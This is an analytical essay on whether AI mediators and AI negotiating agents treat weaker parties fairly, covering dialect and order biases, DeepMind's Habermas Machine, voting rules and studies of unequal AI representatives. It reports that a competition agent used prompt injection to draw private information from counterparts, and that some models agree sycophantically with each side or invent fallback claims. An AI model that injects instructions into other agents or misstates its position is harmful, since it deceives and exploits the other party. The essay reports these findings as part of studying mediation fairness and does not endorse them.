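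Even closely related models can differ in how often they favor the first answer. For 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini usually preferred whichever answer came first. GPT-4.1-mini did so for 17, which could easily be chance. The simulated jurors in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) also tended to keep their early impressions, which resembles Cobb and Rifkin's argument that the first story frames a human mediation.

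An order effect favors the stronger party only if that party tends to get the better position. On a complaints platform the customer usually writes first, so a preference for the first account would help customers. But a company with thousands of disputes can learn which position works best and try to get it, while a customer with one dispute can't.

People can't easily keep their dialect out of their messages. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found bias against African American English in tweets, both when models rated a tweet alone and when they compared it with one in standard American English. Comparison made the bias worse, and so did naming the dialect. This is worrying for mediation, where a model normally reads two people's messages together.

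*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) examined how models describe people as neighbors and as roommates, two settings that often produce disputes. Nine of ten models associated speakers of African American English more strongly with negative adjectives as neighbors, and all ten did as roommates. No model did so in either setting for one of the other varieties of English. The pattern held for models from several parts of the world, so choosing a different developer would not necessarily avoid it.

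*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found similar results when it compared sentences in seven regional dialects with standard German versions. Every model tested was biased against dialect speakers, both in the adjectives it associated with them and in the decisions it made about them. Here too, explicitly labeling someone a dialect speaker had a larger effect than the dialect itself. Removing such labels from a case file would therefore help, but the parties' own words would still reveal their dialect.

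None of these dialect studies measured settlement terms. A model that links a speaker with unflattering adjectives might still propose a fair deal, especially if it works from a list of priorities instead of the raw messages. The studies give reason to suspect that some parties would do worse, but they don't estimate how much worse.

### From verdicts to concessions

The right to refuse a biased mediator's proposal protects a party with a good fallback much more than one with a poor fallback. In the two-issue example, Party 2 has only 40 points to fall back on, so a mediator could favor Party 1 heavily before Party 2 refused.

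An AI mediator could favor one party without expressing any view about who is right. Suppose the parties are close to agreeing on the trade worth 200 points to each, and Party 1 writes with great certainty and cites several rules. The mediator treats Party 1's position as fixed and asks Party 2 to give up ten units of B to keep the talks going. After four such requests, Party 1 has 240 points and Party 2 has 120. Anglo mediators in Albuquerque did something similar with minority claimants' demands for money. A test that asked the model to name the winner could miss this bias.

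A mediator's questions can also put more of the burden on one side. In another of Westermann and colleagues' sample disputes, Jane says that seeds she ordered from John's website never arrived, and John says he has no record of the order. GPT-4 asked Jane for an order number or confirmation email and told John to be patient and check his system once she replied. This is a sensible way to find the order, but John controls the records and could have searched for her name at once. One message can't establish a tendency, but if a mediator regularly asked customers for proof while telling businesses to be patient, customers would have more work to do and more chances to fail.

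Making a party's messages more polite can also weaken its bargaining position. LLMediator offers to reword angry messages, and one of its examples is a complaint about a water leak that ends with a threat to go to court. GPT-4 replaces the threat with a remark that it would be great to find a solution "before considering legal action". The new wording is calmer, but it makes a lawsuit sound less likely, and the lawsuit may be the writer's best fallback. LLMediator lets the writer send the original instead, but a mediator that passed on only the softened version would take that choice away.

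Meeting each party privately could reduce some of the biases found in judging, because the mediator would not compare their messages side by side. But it may also make the model more likely to agree with whoever is talking to it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) measures this tendency with 60 disputes, such as whether roommates should wash their dishes right after dinner. It presents each dispute from both sides to separate support for a position from support for the user who holds it. A mediator that agreed with each party in turn might seem fair to both while leaving them further from agreement.

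Biased verdict predictions affect mediation most directly, because they distort a party's view of what it can expect if talks fail. Suppose a domain name is worth $9,000 to the person who registered it. At the average rate in Pawar and colleagues' contested cases, the registrant has a one-in-three chance of keeping it, so fighting the complaint is worth $3,000 before costs. A mediator that relied on the Mistral model would almost certainly predict that the registrant would lose, and a $500 offer from the trademark owner would look generous.

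## AI-drafted group statements and minority views

When neighbors, committee members or citizens try to agree on a shared text, the stronger side is often the larger one, because it can outvote the others even without a lawyer or a better alternative to agreement. An AI mediator that drafts a statement to please as many people as possible could leave out what the minority cares about and still win broad approval.

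### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known experiments on AI-drafted group statements come from Google DeepMind. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science* in 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe the Habermas Machine. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Members of a group, usually five people, deal with the system privately and never talk to each other. A typical question is whether the United Kingdom should lower its voting age to 16, and each question takes about 15 minutes:

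1. Each member writes a short opinion, averaging 65 words.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements that try to express the group's common ground.
3. A second model reads each member's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, as if the members had held an election.
5. The members rank a set of statements chosen this way, and the same voting rule picks the winner.
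6. Each member writes a private critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, which the members rank before choosing between the initial and revised winners.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind language model that is much less capable than today's best models. In all, 5,734 people in the UK took part in the experiments.

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and picked one person in each at random to mediate. The mediators were trained and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The other members preferred the system's statement 56 percent of the time. Its statements were longer (an average of 126 words against 105), but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters judged them clearer, more informative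 and better at capturing the majority's perspective. The ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements included the minority's view, so the 56 percent figure isn't evidence that the system served minorities better than the human mediators.

The critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 people in total, members preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64 to 68 percent of the time. To test whether they preferred it only because it came later and they had worked on it, Tessler and colleagues had another 245 people rank revisions that used their critiques alongside revisions that ignored them. The revisions that used the critiques ranked higher.

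### How much the minority influenced the text

To measure each side's influence, Tessler and colleagues used embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question, they found the direction in which texts that agree with a proposal differ from texts that disagree. Every opinion and every group statement then has a position along that line. The positions of people's opinions matched their own ratings of the proposal fairly well, with a correlation of .64. The researchers could then estimate the weight *w* that a statement gave to the minority:

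statement's position = (1 − *w*) × majority's average position + *w* × minority's average position

Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and the initial statements gave their views a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the initial statement tends to appeal to the majority, so the minority criticizes it and the revision moves in the minority's direction. On a scale from 0 (full disagreement) to 1 (full agreement), if the majority averaged 0.8 and the minority 0.2, the initial statement would be at about 0.63 and the revised one at about 0.58. A statement that gave both sides equal weight would be at 0.5.

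This is good evidence that the system did not ignore minorities, but position is a crude measure of influence. A statement that proposes lowering the voting age and adding compulsory civics lessons to meet the minority's concerns could have the same position as one that only says that opinions differ. The minority would probably find the first much more useful.

People's own opinions moved toward the majority, even though the revised statements gave the minority extra weight. About 77 percent of the discussions began with some disagreement. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 percent. A majority has more members to lose, so if everyone had been equally likely to change sides, minorities should have grown more often than majorities. The figures therefore suggest that people in the minority were considerably more likely to switch.

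It isn't clear why they switched. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements did not move significantly further toward the majority (p = .37), so slanted drafting is not an obvious explanation. Reading other people's views doesn't seem to be enough to cause the shift, since members of 75 other groups read and rated each other's opinions without a group statement and did not converge. With the Habermas Machine, the gap between the two sides' shares grew by about eight percentage points, as when a 60–40 split becomes 64–36.

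Members may have found the group statement persuasive, or they may have deferred to it because it was presented as the group's view. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling some members that the same text came from a single stranger. Members' views showed signs of similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be this kind of private mediation rather than anything specific to AI.

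### Counting the votes

The voting rule can favor the majority even if everything before it works perfectly. An earlier DeepMind system combined members' predicted ratings instead of their rankings. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, used a family of formulas known as social welfare functions:

W = [(*u*₁^(1−α) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−α)) / *n*]^(1/(1−α))

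Here *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the members' predicted levels of agreement, and α sets how much the formula penalizes inequality. If α is 0, W is the average of these levels. As α approaches 1, W ranks statements by the product of the levels, much as the Nash solution does for gains over fallbacks. When α is very large, W depends only on the level of the least satisfied member.

An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Three members of a group want to lower the voting age, two do not, and all five rate three statements from 1 to 7.

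| Statement | Each of the three | Each of the two | Average | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the voting age for all elections | 7 | 1 | 4.6 | 343 | 1 |
| Lower it for local elections only | 6 | 3 | 4.8 | 1,944 | 3 |
| Consult young people before deciding | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 1,024 | 4 |

The average and the product both favor lowering the voting age for local elections, while the rule that protects the least satisfied member favors consultation. But in a ranked vote, lowering the age for all elections beats each alternative by three to two. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which picks any option that wins all its head-to-head contests, so it would choose the statement that two of the five members like least. Tessler and colleagues call the simulated election fair because everyone's vote has equal weight. Equal weight keeps the system from discounting anyone's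 vote, but a majority can still win every time.

Rankings have an advantage, though. Adding up ratings requires comparing one person's points with another's, and it rewards exaggeration. For example, if the three members in the majority rated the local-elections statement 5 instead of 6, its average would fall to 4.2 and their favorite would win. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) gives both reasons for preferring rankings and adds that designers could adjust the voting rule to amplify minority voices.

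In practice, the rule may matter less than the example suggests. Bakker and colleagues tested different welfare functions with human participants and found no reliable difference in the average or lowest level of agreement. They think the statements already took both majority and minority views into account. Another possible reason is that the 16 candidates in each batch came from the same model and were too similar for the rule to make much difference.

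### Writing the candidates and predicting the votes

According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, the Habermas Machine had no special mechanism to make its candidate statements diverse, beyond preventing exact duplicates. Its voting rule keeps very similar candidates from splitting their supporters' votes, but no voting rule can select a compromise that the model never wrote. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, therefore argue that adding a fair vote at the end still leaves the model in control of the agenda.

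One method builds fairness into how the statement is written. A language model stands in for each group member and scores the possible next tokens (words or parts of words) as the statement is generated. One version of the method looks for the statement that does best for the least satisfied member. Its statements suited the least satisfied stand-in better than the Habermas Machine's did, though the judgments of models standing in for people are weaker evidence than those of the people themselves.

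Another version produces a lottery over statements. No subgroup should be able to do better by taking its proportional share of the probability and assigning it to statements of its own. In a group of five, two dissenters would have a claim to 40 percent of the probability. A lottery that always produced a statement they considered worthless would violate this condition, because they would prefer a 40 percent chance of a statement they liked.

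The system must also predict everyone's preferences about equally well. If it often mispredicts the preferences of people who write hesitantly, or in a dialect that language models tend to rate unfavorably, it will cast their simulated votes for the wrong statements. Bakker and colleagues warn that confident or authoritative writers could gain influence this way, which might worsen existing power imbalances.

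One of their tests gives a rough idea of what members could lose if the system misinterpreted their opinions. They left one or two people's opinions out of the drafting without telling them, then asked everyone to rate the statement. Those left out agreed with it 0.47 points less on a seven-point scale but rated its quality about as highly as the others did. A person whose opinion was misinterpreted might therefore see a well-written statement without realizing that it had missed their point. The critiques give that person a chance to object, provided that the system interprets the critique more accurately than it did the opinion.

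A more advanced model would not necessarily fix the problem by itself. Tessler and colleagues found evidence that their specially trained Chinchilla models outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger, newer model that was given instructions but no special training. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* proposes showing people the system's predictions about them so they can correct mistakes.

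### A slate instead of a single statement

A group that doesn't need a single position can publish several. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) designed a procedure that summarizes a population's opinions in a short list of statements and guarantees a form of representation to minorities that are large enough.

Suppose 100 people want five statements, each representing 20 people. The procedure finds the statement and group of 20 people that make the group's lowest rating as high as possible. It assigns that group to the statement, then repeats the search with the remaining people. Fish and colleagues prove that the result satisfies a condition they call balanced justified representation. For example, if any 20 people would all rate the same statement 5 or higher, at least one of them is assigned a statement that he or she rates 5 or higher.

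This prevents the procedure from completely ignoring a united minority of 20, but the other 19 may still get statements they dislike, and a minority of 15 has no guarantee. The proof assumes that a model can write the best possible statement for any set of people and predict everyone's ratings perfectly. If the model could consider only 16 of the 100 people at a time, no procedure could guarantee representation in every case. Fish and colleagues show that random samples are enough when people's opinions follow patterns that are not too complex, a more realistic assumption than the worst case.

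They tested the predictions on 100 Americans' views about abortion, using GPT-4o. When two ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7 percent of the time. Its average error was 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, so the guarantee holds only approximately in practice, and errors could be larger than average for people with unusual views. Still, a new sample of 100 people rated the procedure's five statements highly. Each person rated the statement that best fitted them, with 20 people assigned to each statement. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well".

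A slate can also make a small minority look too large. If 90 percent of people support a policy, a slate with one statement for it and one against suggests an even split. A sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), addresses this by giving space to each opinion in proportion to how many people hold it. A slate would be less useful in a contract negotiation, since the parties usually have to sign the same terms.

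### Agreement on words

Critics object that endorsing a statement is different from settling a disagreement. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues that the Habermas Machine overemphasizes agreement, confines participation to private exchanges with a machine and reduces people to supplying and rating opinions. Volpe, cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), points out that Habermas himself did not make consensus the goal of deliberation. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post for *Communications of the ACM*, argues that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic participation depends.

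In one of Bakker and colleagues' examples, three people discussed whether to lower speed limits. One wanted lower limits because fast driving causes pollution, wastes fuel and kills people, and the other two were mostly content with the current ones. The system wrote a statement that described the current limits as appropriate and proposed both stricter enforcement near places such as schools and education for drivers on fuel efficiency and pollution. The statement included the dissenter's reasons but left out the demand for lower limits. It could still count as a success for the minority if influence were measured by whose words shaped the text.

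Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a continuing disagreement. In two-thirds of rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did, which suggests more than polite approval. But they were answering survey questions, and approving a statement did not commit them to paying a tax or obeying a speed limit.

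Vague wording is another way to get approval without resolving anything. In the two-issue example, both parties might give the highest rating to a promise to "share A and B in a way that respects everyone's priorities", yet all 400 points would still be in dispute. The outside raters found the Habermas Machine's statements more informative than the human mediators', so vagueness was not an obvious problem in groups of five. However, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that seeking endorsement from thousands of people could lead to short statements with little content. Fish and colleagues' guarantee requires each statement to express a whole viewpoint, because they expected that letting people count partial agreement across several statements would favor vague, inoffensive ones.

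Pressure to conform is harder to rule out. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that participants in the DeepMind experiments almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view, though people may not notice such pressure. In a separate trial, a representative sample of 200 people from the UK met online once a week for three weeks. Support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39 to 51 percent, while views on Brexit did not change. If people were yielding to whatever the machine wrote, their views on Brexit might have changed too.

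In an experiment at Delft University of Technology, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Consensus or Diversity?*) had 16 students discuss climate policies in groups of four with two kinds of AI assistance. One assistant summarized the conversation and looked for common ground. The other presented a perspective missing from the discussion, drawn from a Dutch survey of more than 12,000 people. When the AI looked for common ground, more students moved in the direction their group had initially favored. The sample is too small for the result to be more than suggestive, but it gives some reason for concern. A mediator could easily raise missing arguments before drafting a compromise.

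*Beyond Moderation* reports more favorable results for AI drafting. Its system writes consensus statements between rounds of discussion, lets participants vote on them and suggests what to discuss next. Participants preferred the resulting conversations and outcomes, and the effects were strongest among those who began with the most extreme views. For *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, Jäske, Kulha and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with about 400 Finnish students in spring 2026. The experiment separates the effect of using AI to learn about a topic from the effect of using it to combine people's views, but the abstract gives no results.

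### Summarizing thousands of opinions

Public bodies already use AI on far larger groups than the Habermas Machine handled. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how AI-assisted analysis helped Fort Collins, Colorado, deal with more than 4,000 long responses from residents about a contested land-use decision. Officials who receive such an analysis can't easily tell whether it has left anyone out, and residents can correct it only if the city shows it to them and asks for corrections.

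Minority views seem to get less attention in summaries of this kind. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives, and asked respondents whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. They then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

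| How the researchers identified minority opinions | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
|---|---|---|
| People said their view was unusual | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Software found the opinion's content unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |

When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the gap was 0.001 to 0.002, so the difference in group sizes doesn't explain the results. A gap of 0.08 is also fairly large for this test, since the best and worst models' overall scores differed by only 0.07.

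The two methods identified mostly different people. Many of the people who called their own view unusual were expressing uncertainty or describing a personal experience, while the software picked out rare arguments, such as a claim that tariffs encourage discussion of race. A model could leave out uncertain opinions because they are hard to summarize, even if it has no preference for the majority. The scores also come from a small model trained on human ratings, not from the people who wrote the opinions, and their correlation with people's judgments was only about .48.

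The same study's current text reports that the order of opinions has no meaningful effect on summaries, although *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), a position paper that warns against false consensus, cites the study as evidence that it does. The reported result is reassuring because order can strongly affect a model's verdict between two sides.

These summaries and the Habermas Machine's statements differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but minorities gained influence in the DeepMind experiments after people had seen a draft and criticized it. A city could ask a random sample of residents to criticize a draft, and recruit extra people whose views are rare. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests involving everyone by dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten and having the system combine the tables' statements in stages. Residents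 could check the text at each stage. But if every table had three dissenters and adopted the majority's position, the next stage would receive 100 statements on the same side and no record of the 300 people who disagreed.

### When members can walk away

Much of the Habermas Machine's procedure could help parties negotiate an agreement. A mediator could draft many versions of a contract, predict how each party would respond and invite private critiques. This resembles the single negotiating text, except that it starts from many drafts. A party would therefore gain less by writing the first draft, as long as the mediator did not base all the others on it.

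However, the voting rule is of little use between two parties. In the two-issue example, Party 1 prefers the deal that gives it 240 points and Party 2 120, while Party 2 prefers the deal that gives each of them 200, so the vote is tied. A vote between any two deals on the Pareto frontier would tie in the same way, so the mediator would still need a rule for dividing the gains.

With more parties, a proposal can win a vote and still never become a deal. Suppose three tenants and their landlord each rate two proposals from 1 to 7.

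| Proposal | Each tenant | Landlord | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the rent by 20 percent | 7 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Cut it by 5 percent and extend the leases | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

The larger cut wins both the vote and the comparison of averages. But if the landlord rates having no deal at 4, it will refuse that cut, and the tenants may get no cut at all. Members of a discussion group who dislike the winning statement can only give it a low rating, so Bakker and colleagues' formulas could leave out how people would rate having no deal. A mediator would first have to rule out any proposal that a necessary party would reject.

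The landlord is also a minority of one, so a system that gave minorities extra weight after critiques, as the Habermas Machine did, could help the party that already had the most bargaining power. If the landlord refused to renew one tenant's lease, that tenant would be a minority of one too, but would need the extra weight much more. To tell these cases apart, the mediator needs information about what each party would do without an agreement, because the cases can look the same by head count and by the disagreement in the critiques.

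## Unequal AI advisers and control of the mediator

A landlord with hundreds of tenants can probably afford better advice than any one of them, and may also choose the mediator. These advantages can shape a deal even if the mediator treats everyone alike. Suppose a seller would accept $100 for a sofa, a buyer would pay up to $200, and a mediator always proposes the midpoint between their opening offers. The buyer's AI representative opens at $80. If the seller's representative opens at $200, the mediator proposes $140, and the seller gets $40 of the $100 joint gain. If the seller's representative opens at $300 instead, the mediator proposes $190, and the seller gets $90.

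### When one side has the better model

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal representation in a market where AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then advertised, haggled and closed deals without a mediator or help from the employees.

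Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The participants did not know about this difference.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
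| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | .001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | .057 |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | .030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | .015 |
| Satisfaction with each deal (1–7) | 0.22 higher | .378 |

The price effects are large for a market with a median price of $12. In one case, the same seller's broken bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did. Anthropic reports that Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. But this $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, so the two groups of buyers were probably buying somewhat different things.

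The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice. Participants rated fairness on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant a balanced deal and either end meant that one side had been treated unfairly. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. By then, participants had seen their results from all four markets, a comparison people rarely get in real life. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. This group is too small to rule out a moderate preference for Opus, and an average near 4 could also result from complaints in both directions. The participants were also volunteers trading small items with colleagues, so they may have had little reason to complain.

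Still, satisfaction is weak evidence of fairness. Even if all of a mediator's users say it treated them well, some may have received worse terms than they could have.

A sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), had AI agents trade books on behalf of employees. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books matched its owner's on 61 percent of pairs, compared with about half for guessing. The market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their owners, and less because they traded badly. The same lack of information limits what a mediator can do with two AI representatives. If each had a 61 percent chance of knowing which of two issues its owner cared about more, and their mistakes were independent, both would be right only about 37 percent of the time.

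### How much the model can matter

Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reported in December on research into which AI system comes out ahead when two bargain. The article names no models, but its description matches *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, an April paper by Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), a mostly Yale team. The team had five models from 2025, all well behind today's best, haggle over the price of one item for up to ten rounds. Every model had the same expert advice on strategy and played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The seller always named a price first. The table shows how much of the gain each model captured when it reached a deal.

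| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% |

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times the lowest price it could accept, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded quickly enough to close 95.6 percent of the deals that could have benefited both sides. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, but it got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals of any buyer, at 86.4 percent. A party whose representative is too agreeable may therefore get worse terms and close fewer deals.

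A strong representative can also push a weaker one into a deal worse than no deal. When no price could suit both sides, GPT-4.1 sellers facing an o3 buyer sold at a loss 11.5 percent of the time. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives an example of an agent that paid $900 for an iPhone when its user had hoped to spend $500. A mediator that knew each party's real limit could block such deals without deciding how to divide gains.

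Stanford HAI also reports that buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2 percent more in retail negotiations. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that a model's ability made little difference when it was buying and more when it was selling. But a small change in price can shift a large share of the gain from a deal. If the seller of a chair would accept $95 and the buyer would pay $105, raising the price by 2 percent moves about $2 of the $10 gain from the buyer to the seller.

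### Do AI representatives use a strong position?

An AI representative might fail to use its client's good fallback, or fail to notice that the other side's is poor. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, tested this with a house that the seller would sell for at least $225,000 and the buyer would buy for at most $235,000. The same model played both sides. The researchers then made one side stronger or weaker by changing its fallback and its time pressure. These are the median prices, in thousands of dollars, when the models also had information about the house:

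| Who is strong or weak | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4o mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |

If the models had used their bargaining power, prices would have been higher in the first two rows than in the last two. With GPT-4.1 nano, the seller got the entire gain in all four cases, and with GPT-4o mini, the buyer did. With o4-mini, a strong seller got less than a weak one. When a model ignores bargaining power, its habits determine the outcome instead of the parties' fallbacks, so weak parties aren't generally protected. In the original version of the negotiation, o4-mini invented a fallback 7 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for people, so a mediator shouldn't assume that an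 AI representative's claims are true.

Shah and colleagues tested only small models, and newer ones seem to respond to at least one source of bargaining power. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied supply contracts and included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Differences in patience (how little a party loses by waiting) shifted the division of the gain by about 35 percentage points, differences in model capability by about 17, and pairing leading models from different companies by 7 to 18. Giving both parties the same model would therefore remove the advantage of having a better model, but not the larger advantage of being more patient.

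### Help for one side or both

Many people will probably keep negotiating for themselves and use AI only to prepare. In *When AI Joins the Table* (2024), Rana studied 120 senior executives who negotiated with AI help for one side, both sides or neither. When only one side had help, buyers with AI did 48.2 percent better than their counterparts, and sellers with AI did 40.6 percent better. When both sides had help, their joint gains were 84.4 percent higher than without AI, and the two sides' gains differed by only 2.2 percent.

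These results are striking but need independent confirmation. NegoAI's podcast episode *Why AI Gives Negotiators 48% Better Outcomes (Even Without Trust)*, in which Rana presents the findings, also promotes Rana's AI workflows for sales and procurement teams. The help included two and a half hours of training, an hour of preparation with the model and a three-minute consultation during the talks, so a tenant who opens a free chatbot the night before a mediation may gain much less.

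To benefit from an adviser, people also have to take its advice. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people bargained in groups of three, helped by an AI that advised them, commented on their proposals or negotiated for them. The AI's proposals created more joint gains than people's own, but people who kept control of their decisions often changed or ignored its suggestions and traded much as they would have without it. Two parties with the same adviser could therefore benefit quite differently from it.

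Advice can also make agreement harder. According to Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, attorneys complain that clients who use AI develop unrealistic expectations and bring up inaccurate or irrelevant case law. In the two-issue example, suppose Party 1's adviser tells it to expect 230 points and Party 2's adviser tells it to expect 190. No deal gives both of them that much, so they may walk away from the trade worth 200 to each. That would leave Party 1 with 160 points and Party 2 with 40. Party 2 would lose four times as much as Party 1, even though the two advisers were about equally overoptimistic.

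### Skill at steering an AI

Two people with the same model may still differ in how well they direct it, and the evidence on how much this matters is mixed. In Project Deal, sellers who asked their agents to bargain aggressively received about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from higher asking prices. Buyers who did the same did not pay less. In Project Swap, too, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. Anthropic notes that this is somewhat in tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed.

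A 2025 MIT competition also suggests that skill matters. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh describes how contestants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for agents, which then held over 180,000 negotiations about a chair, a rental contract and a job. The overall winner's agent worked through its goals, possible concessions and the other side's priorities before making offers. Warm agents generally did better than cold ones because they kept the other side talking, while aggressive agents sometimes got better terms but caused more impasses.

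These results may conflict less than they seem to. Participants in Project Deal mostly described a style they liked, such as friendly or tough, while the contestants could test and refine their instructions. If instructions help only after such testing, a company with thousands of similar disputes has far more reason to do it than a customer with one. Jared Curhan, who helped run the competition, says that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, because a party with very poor alternatives may stay even when the other side is disrespectful. The stronger party could then bargain coldly without losing the deal.

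One of the agents that claimed the most value tried to get its counterparts to reveal private information through prompt injection, which means writing a message so that another model treats it as an instruction. A mediator is an even more attractive target because it holds both sides' private information.

Instructing the mediator to keep secrets may not be enough, but its designers can limit the information a party could extract from it. They could use a separate copy of the model to talk to each party, so that the copy reading Party 1's messages never has access to Party 2's fallback. A conventional program that doesn't read messages could compare the parties' numbers and check that each proposal is better for each party than its fallback.

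### Would cheap AI help close the gap?

Stronger parties have long had lawyers and trained negotiators, while weaker parties have often had no one to help them. Cheap AI help could therefore narrow the gap even if the stronger party's model is somewhat better. *PieArena Language Agents Negotiating Against Yale MBAs* reports that AI agents outperformed trained Yale MBAs. MIT Sloan Executive Education's *AI Meets Negotiation* says AI is making good negotiation training available to many more people, but the page advertises courses and gives no data to support this claim.

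Cost need not be a serious obstacle in a single dispute. At the prices Bergemann and colleagues list, a negotiation with 100,000 tokens of input and 10,000 of output would cost about 28 cents with o3 and 6 cents with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It may be harder to recognize that a better model is worth having, since people in Project Deal who had the weaker one showed little sign of noticing.

The experiment by Bergemann and colleagues also gives an idea of how much equal access could achieve. Against a seller using o3, a buyer using Gemini 2.5 Flash got only 11.6 percent of the gain, while a buyer using o3 got 32.3 percent, which still left the seller with about two-thirds. When DeepSeek-V3 played both sides, the buyer got 48.5 percent. It seems that o3 was much better than DeepSeek-V3 at exploiting the seller's right to name the first price, so giving o3 to both sides closed the gap in skill but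 made that right matter more.

A mediator can make the procedure fairer, for example by asking both sides for confidential offers at the same time or by starting from its own draft. Equal advice and a fair procedure are therefore more useful together than separately, although neither changes what each party would get without a deal.

### Who controls the mediator

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter distinguished repeat players, such as insurers and landlords, from people who go to court once. Repeat players learn how the system works and get to know the people who run it. They can write the contracts that are later disputed, settle cases that might set a precedent against them, and fight the ones they expect to win. These advantages help them even when the judge is impartial.

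In private dispute resolution, a repeat player may have another advantage, because it can bring the decision-maker more business. In a 1997 study of employment arbitration, Lisa Bingham found that employees recovered a smaller share of what they claimed from employers that used arbitration repeatedly than from those that did not. Arbitrators may have favored repeat employers to protect their own income, but experienced employers may also present their cases better or settle the strongest claims before arbitration. A more neutral decision-maker would remove any such favoritism, but not the effects of better presentation or selective settlement.

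A mediator has less power than an arbitrator because the parties can refuse its proposals. An AI mediator also has no career to protect, but the company that sells it wants business. Suppose a retailer sends 1,000 disputes with its customers to a mediation service each year, and each side pays $10 per dispute. The customers pay half the fees, but only the retailer decides whether the service keeps the $20,000 in annual fees. Splitting the fees equally therefore doesn't give the two sides equal influence over the service.

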